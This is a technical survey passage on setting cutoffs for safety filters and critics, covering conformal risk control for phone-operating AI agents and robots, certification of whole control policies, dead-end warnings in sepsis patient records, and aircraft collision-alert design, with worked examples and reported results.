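Conformal risk control uses one set of recorded cases to compare all cutoffs. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply it to AI agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. The agent's proposed actions pass through the same kind of filter as a robot's, and the cutoff comes from the following steps:

1. Record n proposed actions that played no part in training the critic. Label each one harmful or harmless, and store its hazard value.
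2. For each possible cutoff, count the harmful actions with a hazard value at or below it. These are the ones that the filter would have let through.
3. Take the largest cutoff for which (count + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the tolerance.

With 199 cases and a tolerance of 5%, the count plus 1 can be at most 10, so the cutoff may let through up to 9 harmful actions. It lies just below the tenth-lowest hazard value among the harmful actions. With a tolerance of 1%, 99 cases are enough only if the cutoff lets through no harmful actions. With fewer than 99 cases, no cutoff meets the 1% tolerance, because even a count of zero gives a fraction above 1%.

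Only the order of the hazard values affects which actions the filter refuses. If a critic's outputs are all ten times too small, the cutoff is also ten times smaller and the filter refuses the same actions. Even if the critic's outputs are random, the filter keeps harm within the tolerance, but only by refusing a large share of the harmless actions.

The labels can be harder to get than the hazard values, because labeling requires knowing what refused actions would have done. On a phone, a person can often tell from the screen that a tap would send money to the wrong account. For a robot, someone usually has to carry out the action in a simulator or on the robot itself.

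### What the guarantee covers

The probability that the next proposed action is both harmful and carried out is guaranteed to be at most the tolerance. This guarantee requires the recorded cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. Independent cases from the same unchanging source meet this condition.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual proof. If the cutoff were chosen from all n + 1 cases, including the new one, at most a share α of them, where α is the tolerance, would be harmful and pass. Since the new case is equally likely to be any of them, its probability of being harmful and passing is at most α. In practice the new case's label is unknown, so the rule adds 1 to the count of harmful cases that pass, as if the new case were one of them. This can only lower the cutoff, and a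 lower cutoff never lets through an action that a higher one would refuse.

The last step requires a loss that never falls as the cutoff rises. The proof in *CORA* omits this step. It averages over all n + 1 cases at a cutoff set using only n of them, which exchangeability alone does not justify. The conclusion still holds because raising the cutoff never reduces the number of harmful actions that pass.

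The probability is also an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. With 199 cases, a tolerance of 5% and enough harmful actions, the true harm rate at the chosen cutoff is above 5% for about 46% of calibration sets, and above 7% for about one in ten. A team that wants more certainty about its own cutoff can allow 4 harmful actions instead of 9, which gives it about 97% confidence that the true rate is at most 5%.

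The formula limits harmful actions that are carried out as a share of all proposed actions, including those the filter refuses. If 5% of proposals are harmful and carried out, and the filter refuses 80% of proposals, a quarter of the actions carried out are harmful. Feng, Du and colleagues describe a 1% budget as a limit on the harmful share of autonomous actions, which is a stronger limit than their formula provides. A filter that does nothing can also satisfy the formula. If only 4% of proposals are harmful, a 5% tolerance permits all of them once the calibration set is large enough.

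### Spending the whole harm budget

Feng, Du and colleagues compared fixed cutoffs with a calibrated one on 1,075 held-out actions, using a 5% budget.

| Cutoff | Actions carried out | Harmful actions carried out, as a share of all proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85.77% | 0.56% |
| 0.9 | 89.02% | 1.86% |
| 0.952 (calibrated) | 89.95% | 2.42% |

They favour the calibrated cutoff because it lets the agent do the most while staying within the tolerance. But judging by the percentages, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.952 let through 45 more actions, 20 of them harmful. Calibration finds the largest cutoff that the tolerance allows, whether or not the extra actions are worth the harm. A team that can quantify the harm of a failure may prefer a lower cutoff.

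Another experiment used the same cutoff but added a second model, which reviews each refused action and recommends stopping, reconsidering or asking the user. In that experiment, 5.67% of proposals were harmful and carried out, which is over the budget. More actions were carried out overall, so the second model probably let some refused actions through. If both experiments used the same 1,075 cases, it let through 36 more actions, 35 of them harmful. The guarantee covers only the filter, so any later step that can reverse a refusal needs its own calibration.

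Actions from the same run also tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 actions from 10 runs carry much less information than 1,000 from separate runs. Feng, Du and colleagues keep all steps of a run together when they divide their data into training, calibration and test sets. This prevents data from leaking between the sets, but steps within the calibration set are still not independent. Taking one action at random from each run would make the calibration examples independent.

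They also adjust for changes in how people use their phones. If a payment app accounts for 5% of calibration cases but 20% of real use, they give its cases four times their original weight. The adjustment can correct the mix of apps, but it cannot account for a new danger within an app, and they do not claim that it fully restores the guarantee.

### Limiting missed alarms

Another conformal method calibrates only on cases that ended in failure, and limits the share of failures that the filter lets through. The formula is the same, but n now counts only failures. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* uses this method for the rice-pouring robot. A latent world model, which predicts future observations in a compressed form, estimates the probability that a planned movement will spill rice. With 50 recorded spills and a 12% tolerance for missed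 alarms, the cutoff was the sixth-lowest probability predicted for those spills, since 6/51 is just below 12%. Fifty spills are too few for a tolerance below about 2%.

They then tested the camera-only model and the one with an added touch sensor, each on 50 bottles full of rice and 50 empty ones. The bottles were opaque, so the camera could not show whether they held rice.

| Model | Full bottles that the robot poured and spilled | Empty bottles that the robot poured |
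|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

A rate of 14% is 7 spills in 50, with a 95% interval of 6% to 27%, so both results are compatible with the 12% target. Calibration gave both models about the same rate of spills, but the camera model's poorer predictions led to many more refusals of harmless pours.

A threshold set from successful runs guarantees a limit on false alarms, but not on missed failures. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), for example, sets its alarm level from normal runs of a two-armed robot. An engineer who reads "calibrated at 5%" therefore needs to know which cases the calibration used.

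The choice of calibration cases can also control how far the robot stays from a failure. *AnySafe* (2025) shows that different calibration sets produce unsafe regions of different sizes around the same failure.

### What a strict tolerance costs in refused actions

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured how conservative a filter is across a wide range of tolerances. In their simulation, a ball moves through a U-shaped maze with one randomly placed block. The ball's position and speed are known, but only the camera images show the block. When the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. An action counts as hazardous if it leads to contact with a wall or the block, either immediately or while the ball brakes afterwards.

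They compared filters built on different compressed versions of the camera image. One filter used the planner's own world model, which was trained to predict what happens next and had discarded the block. Another used a separate network trained only on safety labels. For each calibration, they took one hazardous action from each of 598 runs. The table shows the percentage of safe actions that each filter refused.

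| Tolerance for missed alarms | Planner's world model | Separate safety network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |
| 0.5% | 55.5% | 24.7% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

At a 20% tolerance the two filters are about equal, but at 0.2% the one without information about the block rejects two thirds of all safe actions. A better classifier on the same world model would not solve this, because it must still give the same decision for any two scenes the filter cannot distinguish. When Mootz and colleagues grouped similar situations and actions together, 96–97% of safe actions fell into a group that also contained a hazard, compared with 44–46% for the safety network.

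A filter can also meet the overall tolerance while missing many hazards of one kind. At a 2% tolerance, both filters missed about 2% of all hazards, but the filter on the planner's world model missed 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused, compared with 2.9% for the safety network. Walls caused most hazards, so the low miss rate on those kept the overall rate near 2%. A team that cares about a particular kind of accident would need a calibration set for that kind alone.

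The researchers also ran the planner with each filter at the 2% setting. Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of reachable goals but hit a wall in 37% of runs and the block in 11%. The filter on the planner's own world model cut wall collisions to 1% of runs and block collisions to 3%, but the ball reached only 39% of goals. With the safety network, the ball still reached 72% of goals, and it hit a wall in 6% of runs and the block in 1%. These collision rates are not guaranteed, because the calibration data came from random actions and the planner proposes different ones.

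### When the filter changes its own data

The planner's case illustrates the main objection to calibrating a cutoff. A cutoff changes what the robot does, which changes the states it visits, so the recorded cases no longer represent those states. Suppose 10% of recorded proposals came from beside a pit, where 20% of proposals are harmful and pass the cutoff, and no harmful proposals pass elsewhere. The harm rate in the calibration set is then 2%. But if the filter's refusals leave the robot beside the pit for half of its steps, the rate rises to 10%.

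In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on simulated robot arms that follow written instructions. The monitor rewords the instruction and checks how much the robot's planned movements differ between versions. When the difference is large, the controller plans again after fewer steps. They set a threshold to flag 10% of decisions in successful runs, but it flagged 15.6% on ordinary runs and 33.3% when the controller responded to the alarms. The controller checks more often in uncertain situations, so these make up more of its decisions than they did in the calibration data. A threshold moved to another group of tasks flagged 39% of decisions instead of 10%.

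Other researchers acknowledge the problem in their own methods. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) notes that the calibration runs may switch between task and fallback policies differently from the final system. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), which studies adaptive cruise control, concludes that calibration over whole runs requires a fixed filter. Anyone who uses the calibrated value to change the filter needs new data or a separate bound on the effect of the change.

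*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) provides such a bound. It assumes a known limit on how much a run's score can rise when one policy replaces another from the same starting state, and adds an allowance for this rise to the old threshold. A loose limit makes the new threshold very cautious.

Another approach is to recalibrate until the threshold stops changing. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) does this for robots that interact with other moving agents, and changes the threshold by only a fraction of the recalculated difference each round. If the old threshold is 0.10, recalibration on new data gives 0.30, and the step size is a quarter, the next threshold is 0.15. Small steps keep each round's data similar to the last, and the paper proves that its procedure eventually converges. However, every round requires new runs, and the thresholds used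 before convergence have no guarantee of their own.

A team can also set a cutoff from old data, freeze it and test the filtered policy on new runs. The 299-run rule then applies, because the new runs come from the policy the team will use. If the test fails and the team tries another cutoff, it has to account for having tested more than once.

### Limiting how far a new policy can move

Prinster and colleagues answer the objection by calibrating the policy itself. They start with a policy known to be safe enough and a newly trained one that may not be. A single number, β, limits how much more often the robot may take an action than it would under the safe policy. The combined policy takes each action with a probability proportional to the smaller of the new policy's probability and β times the safe policy's probability.

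For example, suppose the safe policy crosses the three-plank bridge in 5% of runs and otherwise takes the detour, while the new policy crosses in 80%. At β = 2, crossing has a weight of 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 and the detour a weight of 0.2, so the robot crosses in a third of runs. The system can do this by drawing actions from the new policy, accepting a proposal to cross with probability 12.5% and always accepting the detour.

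The combined policy's failure rate can then be estimated from old runs, because each action's probability is known under both the combined policy and the policy that produced the runs. At β = 2, a recorded crossing counts 0.333/0.05 = 6.7 times, since the robot will now cross 6.7 times as often. The method adds one imaginary failure with the largest possible weight, which plays the same role as the 1 in (count + 1)/(n + 1). It starts at the smallest β, where the robot follows the safe policy, and raises β, stopping before the estimate exceeds the tolerance.

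The last column of the table assumes 200 recorded runs of the safe policy, with 10 crossings and 3 falls.

| β | Runs that cross the bridge | True failure rate | Estimate with the imaginary failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 20% | 5.4% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 33% | 9.0% | 12.9% |
| 4 | 50% | 13.6% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 80% | 21.7% | 29.6% |

With a 10% tolerance, the search stops just below β = 1.4. The robot then crosses in about 26% of runs and falls in about 7%. If the true risk were known, the robot could cross in 37% of runs, so the small sample makes it miss some short cuts.

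The search starts from the safe end because the failure rate may go up and down as β changes. Picking the largest β with a low estimated failure rate could select one whose estimate was low only by chance. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that with m possible settings and n calibration cases, the risk can exceed the tolerance by an amount of order √(log(m)/n). For 100 settings and 1,000 cases, that expression is 0.068, which is larger than a 5% tolerance. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the excess is small if adding or removing one case hardly changes the risk at the chosen setting.

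The guarantee in *Conformal Policy Control* depends on a similar stability. For losses between 0 and 1 and a tolerance α below 0.5, the expected loss is at most α + (1 − α)ε, where ε is the average relative change in β when a different case is left out of the data. If that change is 2% and the tolerance is 10%, the bound is 11.8%. The theorem requires exact weights, which take too much computation over many rounds, so the experiments use approximations.

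Prinster and colleagues report three experiments in the main paper:

- In medical question answering, they filtered out doubtful claims and limited the share of false claims among those that remained. This share can rise or fall as the filter gets stricter. Over 25 random splits of the data, their method stayed at or below the target and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. This experiment tested their extension of conformal risk control, without the limit on policy change.
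- In the next experiment, a program chose which data to learn from in three datasets, on robot-arm movement, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. The method kept forbidden choices at the 20% target. In some cases, the program also learned more accurately than it did without the limit.
- In a simplified version of molecule design, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols. Without the limit, over 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. The limit controlled this rate, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

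None of these tests involved a robot whose actions affect the situations it faces later. The theory doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that situations come from a stable source. Treating a whole run as one action would avoid this problem, but the probability ratios would then multiply across steps. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely to take each of 20 steps, it is about 38 times as likely to produce the whole run. A few old runs could then dominate the estimate, and the method would have to keep the new policy close to the safe one. The method therefore answers the objection best when each run contains one main decision, such as a choice of route.

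### Certifying whole policies

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) treats each trained policy as one calibration case. Its system decides whether a controller for an industrial plant is safe enough to install. A "deployment contract", written first, specifies the operating conditions, the highest acceptable failure rate and a conventional controller to fall back on. In the experiments, a policy counted as unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of scenarios drawn from the contract.

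The system works as follows:

1. Simulate the policy under difficult conditions, concentrating on those where it is close to failing and that matter most under the contract.
2. Use a trained network to turn the results into a risk score between 0 and 1.
3. Add a safety margin, calculated from 500 other policies whose safety is known.
4. Install the policy if the score plus the margin is at most 0.05, and reject it if the score alone is above 0.05. Otherwise, abstain and use the conventional controller.

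The margin depends on how much the network underestimated risk for unsafe calibration policies. If an unsafe policy got a score of 0.7, for example, its error is 0.3. For a tolerance of 10%, the margin is the 451st-smallest of the 500 errors. The system can install a policy only if the margin is at most 0.05, so at most 49 calibration policies may have an error above 0.05.

The guarantee is that a new policy has at most a 10% probability of being both unsafe and installed. As with executed harm, the denominator includes everything the system considered, so installing every candidate policy would meet the limit if fewer than 10% of them were unsafe.

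Jang, Baek and colleagues tested the system on a simulated paper mill and a standard simulated chemical plant. On average, 4.4% of the policies it installed were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. It reached a decision on 88.6% of policies and abstained on the rest. The unsafe share rose to 7.2% when conditions differed from the contract by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. With continual recalibration, the share at a 30% difference fell to 9.2%.

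Certifying a complete policy partly answers the objection about changed behaviour, because the tests use the states that this policy visits. But the new policy must be exchangeable with the calibration policies, which came from 18 training configurations with 28 random seeds each. A policy with a different design may not resemble them. Exchangeability also breaks if a team chooses a cutoff by submitting many versions of the policy and keeping one that passes.

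### From a limit per action to a limit per run

The unit of calibration determines what a tolerance of 1% means and how much data it needs.

| One calibration case | What the tolerance limits | Minimum for a 1% tolerance | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proposed action | Harmful actions carried out, among all proposals | 99 actions | How risk adds up over a run |
| A hazardous action | Hazardous actions that pass | 99 hazardous actions | How often the policy proposes them |
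| A complete run at a fixed cutoff | Runs that fail | 299 runs without failure, for 95% confidence | The risk of runs from a particular start |
| A trained policy | Unsafe policies installed, among all candidates | 99 policies | Whether a given installed policy is safe |

The maze experiment shows roughly how many more safe actions a filter refuses when the limit applies to each run instead of each action. Hazards made up 16.8% of the recorded actions, and a run had 60 actions. If at most 5% of proposed actions may be hazards that the filter lets through, it can miss about 30% of hazards and would probably refuse fewer than 5% of safe actions. But if at most 5% of runs may fail, dividing that limit equally among the 60 actions allows about 0.08% per action, so the filter can miss only about 0.5% of hazards. At that setting, the filter with the separate safety network refused 24.7% of safe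 actions, and the one on the planner's world model refused 55.5%.

This calculation assumes that the planner proposes hazards as often as the random actions did, and it adds the risks as if no run could fail twice. A careful planner would propose fewer hazards, so it could use a higher cutoff with the same failure rate per run. A refusal has a much larger downside when it applies to a whole policy, because when *DEPLOY-RL* abstains, the conventional controller runs the plant all the time, including in the many situations where the learned policy would have been safe.

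## Evidence from robots, patient records and systems in service

Experiments on real robots have used far less data than these guarantees require. In *SEVI*, one of the better documented experiments, a robot arm learned by trial and error to plug in a USB connector. When the safety critic raised an alarm, a recovery policy trained on 200 human demonstrations took over. *SEVI* also tested the system on two simulated tasks: pulling the middle block out of a stack of three and fitting a square nut onto a peg.

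### Two thresholds set from 100 runs

For each task, the researchers recorded 50 successful and 50 failed runs before training began, and used them to set two thresholds, one on the hazard value and one on the critic's uncertainty. They tried many pairs of thresholds on these runs, rather than starting from a risk tolerance, and kept the pair that best separated safe actions from unsafe ones. They excluded pairs that accepted or refused nearly everything.

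The last column of the table is calculated from the hazard cutoff and the safety discount, which was 0.99 for every task.

| Task | Hazard cutoff | Uncertainty cutoff | Refuses certain failure within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block (simulated) | 0.44 | 0.56 | 81 steps |
| Nut (simulated) | 0.61 | 0.64 | 49 steps |
| USB (real arm) | 0.65 | 0.45 | 42 steps |

The paper does not explain why the hazard cutoffs differ, but the duration of a step may be one reason. The USB arm acts 10 times a second, so 42 steps take 4.2 seconds. The block task runs at 50 steps a second, so 81 steps take 1.6 seconds. The USB task therefore has the higher cutoff but the earlier warning when the warning is measured in seconds.

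The critics also differ in accuracy. Under familiar conditions, the system recognised 92% of unsafe runs on the block task, 82% on the USB task and 66% on the nut task. The best dividing line between safe and unsafe actions therefore depends on each task's critics. The uncertainty limit also catches some actions that the hazard cutoff would otherwise catch. This limit is strictest on the USB task, so the hazard cutoff there has fewer left to catch. Chance may also explain some of the differences between tasks, since each pair of thresholds comes from only 100 runs.

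A cutoff of 0.65 therefore doesn't mean that the team accepts a 65% risk, and there is no reason to expect it to suit a fourth task. The uncertainty cutoff is a variance on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). At the USB cutoff of 0.45, an estimated hazard of 0.65 has a one-standard-deviation range of 0.49 to 0.78.

The researchers changed both thresholds by 20% to test how much the exact values matter. The final success rate changed by less than 9% on every task. They do not report the change in unsafe events, which matters more for a safety threshold.

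### What the second threshold added

The next table gives the number of unsafe events during training, followed by the success rate of the final policy. The USB figures are averages over three training sessions of three hours each.

| Task | No filter | Ordinary safety critic | Hazard cutoff only | Both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block (simulated) | 270, 67% | 220, 75% | 234, 77% | 154, 81% |
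| Nut (simulated) | 450, 52% | 358, 61% | 360, 63% | 310, 67% |
| USB (real arm) | 56, 71% | 35, 68% | 32, 66% | 15, 83% |

The real arm had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes with both cutoffs, compared with every 3 minutes without a filter. The hazard cutoff alone did about as well as an ordinary critic, so most of the improvement beyond that came from the uncertainty cutoff.

The comparison may exaggerate the value of measuring uncertainty. If the version without the uncertainty test kept the same hazard cutoff, it was also a more lenient filter. A fairer comparison would lower that version's cutoff until both versions intervened equally often.

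Neither threshold fully protects against a change in conditions. When the researchers placed unfamiliar objects near the slot and rearranged the cables, the system recognised 57% of unsafe USB runs, down from 82%.

### Spilled sweets

Another robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* trained a world model on 1,300 recorded movements, 150 of them demonstrations that ended in a spill. The researchers set the cutoff above zero, at 0.3 on the real arm and 0.4 in simulation. The filter's value is based on a classifier's score for predicted camera images, so these numbers are neither probabilities nor distances.

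The test of the filter used a deliberately poor task policy, trained on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by the closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets inside. With an unsealed bag, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter, often losing most of them, and in 4 of 15 runs with it. Three of those four spills were a single sweet. If the filter had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. With only 15 runs, though, the true spill rate with the filter could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 55%.

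The researchers also tried the filter on a good task policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs whether or not the filter was on. The cutoff of 0.3 was therefore strict enough to prevent many spills without interfering with a competent policy.

The same cutoff worked with Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&M's. Those bags are stiffer, and the researchers suggest that the world model could not predict how they would move. With one kind, the filter acted before the spill but too late to prevent it.

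A simulated test in the same paper shows how much a small change in the hazard cutoff can affect results. An arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. Lowering the cutoff of an SQRL-style critic from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced the runs with a toppled block from 14 to 11 out of 50, but successful runs fell from 34 to 4. In most of the remaining runs, the arm never finished the task.

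### A filter that avoids unfamiliar situations

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, extend this filter by treating high uncertainty as a kind of failure. Their robot arm plays Jenga, pulling a block out of a tower without knocking it over. They set the uncertainty threshold from 30 recorded runs as follows:

1. For each run, find the uncertainty level that 90% of its steps do not exceed.
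2. Sort the 30 levels and take the 28th smallest.

By the conformal argument, a new run of the same kind has at least a 90% chance of staying within the threshold for at least 90% of its steps. This guarantee limits false alarms but does not limit how often the tower falls.

The researchers then replayed 50 recorded runs that had toppled the tower, with a filter able to override each action. The tower fell in 8% of runs with the new filter and in 82% with the old one. The old filter overestimated the safety of unfamiliar actions, so it had a stricter cutoff on the safety value (0.2, compared with 0.05 for the new filter), but this did not make up for the errors.

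Every replayed run had originally failed, so this test cannot show how often the filter spoils a good move. A simulated block-pulling task, with 1,000 starting positions for each version, gives some idea of this.

| Result | No filter | Old filter | Uncertainty-aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Succeeded | 58% | 68% | 72% |
| Neither | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Average steps per run | 61 | 70 | 96 |

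The new filter halved the failures, but runs took over 50% longer on average. Part of that increase comes from preventing early failures, which would have ended runs sooner. With a different task policy, trained by imitation, the filter cut failures from 44% to 15%, but the share of runs that neither failed nor succeeded rose from 4% to 28%.

The design includes a third option besides the task and fallback policies. The robot stops and asks for human help if even the fallback action would lead to a highly uncertain situation.

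### Checking during a movement

Most filters check an action once, before it starts. A movement that looks safe then can still become dangerous if the robot drifts or something pushes it. In *Bresa*, Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani (2025) run the critic inside the faster control loop, so it can interrupt a movement and hand over to the recovery policy. They compare this to a spinal reflex, which doesn't wait for the brain.

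They used a cutoff of 0.30 for a simulated navigation task and 0.45 for a robot arm that pushes a peg through a maze by touch. They don't explain these values or test others. The safety discounts were 0.65 and 0.675, so both filters block actions when failure is certain within two steps, despite the different cutoffs. On the navigation task, the comparison method used the same cutoff with a discount of 0.80, so it blocks actions when failure is certain within five steps. The two methods therefore differed in how many steps ahead they covered as well as in how often they checked.

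In the maze, a contact force above 30 newtons counts as a violation. Over 500 simulated training runs, the new method averaged 82 successes and 166 violations, compared with 10.5 successes and 271 violations for a filter that checked only before each movement. The researchers took the best of 12 trained policies, trained it further and moved it to a real arm. The policy completed all 10 runs without a violation, even with added obstacles and a person pushing the arm with a stick.

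Ten runs are too few to establish a low failure rate, and the real arm never ran without the interrupting critic. The test therefore shows that the whole system can work on a physical robot, but not how much the cutoff contributed.

### Limiting a treatment by its risk

Researchers cannot test several cutoffs on severely ill patients, but they can study records of past treatment. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) uses such records to look for medical dead ends, states in which a patient will die whatever the doctors do. The method aims to identify treatments to avoid, because the records contain too little variety to show which treatment is best.

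One network learns from a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without a discount. Its value for treatment a in state s, written Q(s, a), lies between −1 and 0. If the values are exact, −Q(s, a) is the probability of death when the patient receives treatment a now and the best possible treatment afterwards. In this report's terms, this probability is the hazard value under the best fallback policy.

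Instead of a cutoff, they propose a cap on how often a policy may choose each treatment:

probability of choosing a in s ≤ 1 + Q(s, a)

If a treatment has a value of −0.8, for example, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. The proof starts with a treatment that leads directly to death or a dead end with probability at least λ. The patient then dies with at least that probability even under the best later care, so −Q is at least λ. The cap 1 + Q is therefore at most 1 − λ, as required.

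This cap can be much weaker than a cutoff. Suppose one treatment is safe and two others each carry a 50% risk of death. A policy that chooses each risky treatment half the time obeys the cap, but half its patients die even though the safe treatment is always available. The cap also has little effect when there are many options. The study includes 25 treatments, and a policy that picks among them evenly chooses each 4% of the time, so the cap affects only treatments with a risk above 96%. At a true dead end, every treatment's cap is zero, so no policy can satisfy the rule.

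### Warning flags in intensive care

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to the records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at a Boston hospital. Of these patients, 1,881 died. The records cover 44 measurements in four-hour windows. The 25 treatments combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A second network estimates the highest achievable probability of recovery, and the method raises a flag only when both networks agree.

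The red flag applies when the death value is at or below −0.25 and the recovery value is at or below 0.75. The yellow flag uses −0.15 and 0.85. Flags for a patient's condition, rather than for a particular treatment, use the median value over all 25 treatments, because the best value may come from an error on a treatment that doctors rarely gave.

In theory, a true dead end has a death value of exactly −1, far below the researchers' threshold of −0.25. They prove that some threshold separates dead ends from everything else, but the proof does not give its value. They chose −0.25 by looking at histograms for test patients who died and test patients who survived. The reported error rates are probably somewhat too low, because they come from the same patients. The researchers also added extra examples of death to every training batch, which can raise the estimated risk, so a value of −0.25 should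 not be read as a 25% chance of death.

The table gives the share of test patients whose condition raised each flag, by hours before the end of the record. The yellow columns leave out patients with a red flag.

| Hours before the end | Died, red | Died, yellow | Survived, red | Survived, yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 9.7% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 13.4% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
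| 12 | 14.7% | 17.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 15.6% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 17.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The red flag rarely appears for patients who survive, but it misses most who die. Even four hours before the end, 60% of the patients who died had neither flag.

Survivors outnumber deaths by more than nine to one in the test group, so small differences in the share of survivors flagged can greatly change the share of flagged patients who die. If these rates held for all 2,942 test patients 24 hours before the end, about 92% of those with a red flag would die. Adding the yellow flag would more than double the number of deaths flagged in advance, but only about 63% of all flagged patients would die.

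The rates also describe one moment, while a hospital would check the flags throughout a stay. The figure that matters to staff who have to respond is the share of survivors flagged at least once during a stay. A 72-hour stay has 18 four-hour windows. If a survivor had a 1.7% chance of a flag in each window, independently of the others, that share would be 27%. The true share is probably lower, because flags tend to persist from one window to the next.

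Many patients were clearly not at a dead end when they were first flagged. Of the 151 patients with at least 24 hours of records before their first flag and 16 hours after it, 77 survived, though this selection favours survivors because it leaves out anyone who died soon after the flag.

### Why records cannot show what another treatment would have done

The estimated values began to fall 4 to 8 hours before the first flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have helped push patients into dead ends, and that better options were available. The same pattern would appear if doctors had increased the doses because they saw their patients getting worse.

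Suppose 200 patients have identical records, but doctors at the bedside can tell that half of them are sicker. They give a strong drug mostly to the sicker half.

| Patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker | 40 of 80 die (50%) | 12 of 20 die (60%) |
| Less sick | 1 of 20 dies (5%) | 8 of 80 die (10%) |
| All | 41 of 100 die (41%) | 20 of 100 die (20%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, yet in the combined records the death rate is twice as high with the drug as without it. A network trained only on these records would learn to flag the drug as dangerous, even though it saves lives. Adding more patients would not help, because the records omit what the doctors saw.

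Fatemi and colleagues argue that survivors and non-survivors were not inherently different, because their estimated values and organ-failure scores were similar before the flag. But this comparison covers only what the hospital recorded. The researchers leave it to later work to separate the effects of treatment from those of illness.

Also, "death" in the records means the last entry before an expected death, which may be the point where a patient or family asks to stop treatment, so the network may partly be predicting that decision. If doctors used its flags to decide when to stop treatment, the predictions could become self-fulfilling. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the flags to deny anyone treatment.

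### Judging a treatment by its worst outcomes

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the earlier method is too optimistic because it considers only the average outcome. Their networks estimate the whole distribution of outcomes and average the worst share, α, of it, which gives the conditional value at risk. At α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and a smaller α makes the warning more cautious. Training also includes a penalty that lowers the estimated value of treatments missing from the data.

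They report that the new method gives warnings 10 hours earlier on average and increases detection by 20%. A stricter threshold on the old method would also give earlier warnings, so the useful comparison is between the two methods' warning times at the same rate of false alarms among survivors.

If the estimates are exact, changing α has the same effect as changing the threshold. Every patient's outcome is either −1 for death or 0 for survival. If a treatment carries a 5% risk of death, half of the worst 10% of outcomes are deaths, so those outcomes average −0.5. In general, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes is −p/α when the risk p is below α, and −1 otherwise. With α = 0.1, a threshold of −0.25 therefore flags a treatment at a true risk of 2.5%, compared with 25% if the threshold is applied to the ordinary average.

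Any advantage beyond a stricter threshold must come from how the networks learn, including the penalty on unfamiliar treatments. Killian and colleagues also work with missing information. They note that recorded treatment decisions may depend on a patient's lifestyle or insurance, which can bias the estimates.

### Collision warnings for aircraft

Designers of aircraft collision warnings face a similar choice between missed dangers and false alarms. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X as a successor to TCAS, the established system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers computed the ACAS X policy by optimisation rather than having the system learn it from experience, so it is a comparison for learned safety critics rather than an example of one.

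The engineers started from a probabilistic model of how two aircraft move. They assigned a high penalty to a near mid-air collision (passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) and lower penalties to alerts and to reversals of earlier advice. They then used dynamic programming, which works backwards like the bridge calculation, to compute the expected penalty for each piece of advice in each state. In flight, the system looks up these values and gives the advice with the lowest expected penalty.

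The engineers made the system more or less cautious by changing the penalties, and used simulated encounters to compare collision risk with the number of unnecessary alerts. Suppose a near collision carries the same penalty as 1,000 alerts. An alert is then worth giving if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than 0.001. Doubling the penalty for an alert raises that threshold to 0.002, so pilots receive fewer alerts and face a higher risk.

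Unnecessary alerts also create safety risks. They can send an aircraft off its planned path, and pilots who receive too many may respond more slowly.

### Comparing the three kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Robot trials | Whether a filter reduces failures, by running the same task with and without it | Few runs and few tasks |
| Patient records | Whether warnings come before real deaths, in thousands of cases | No outcomes for the treatments that doctors did not give |
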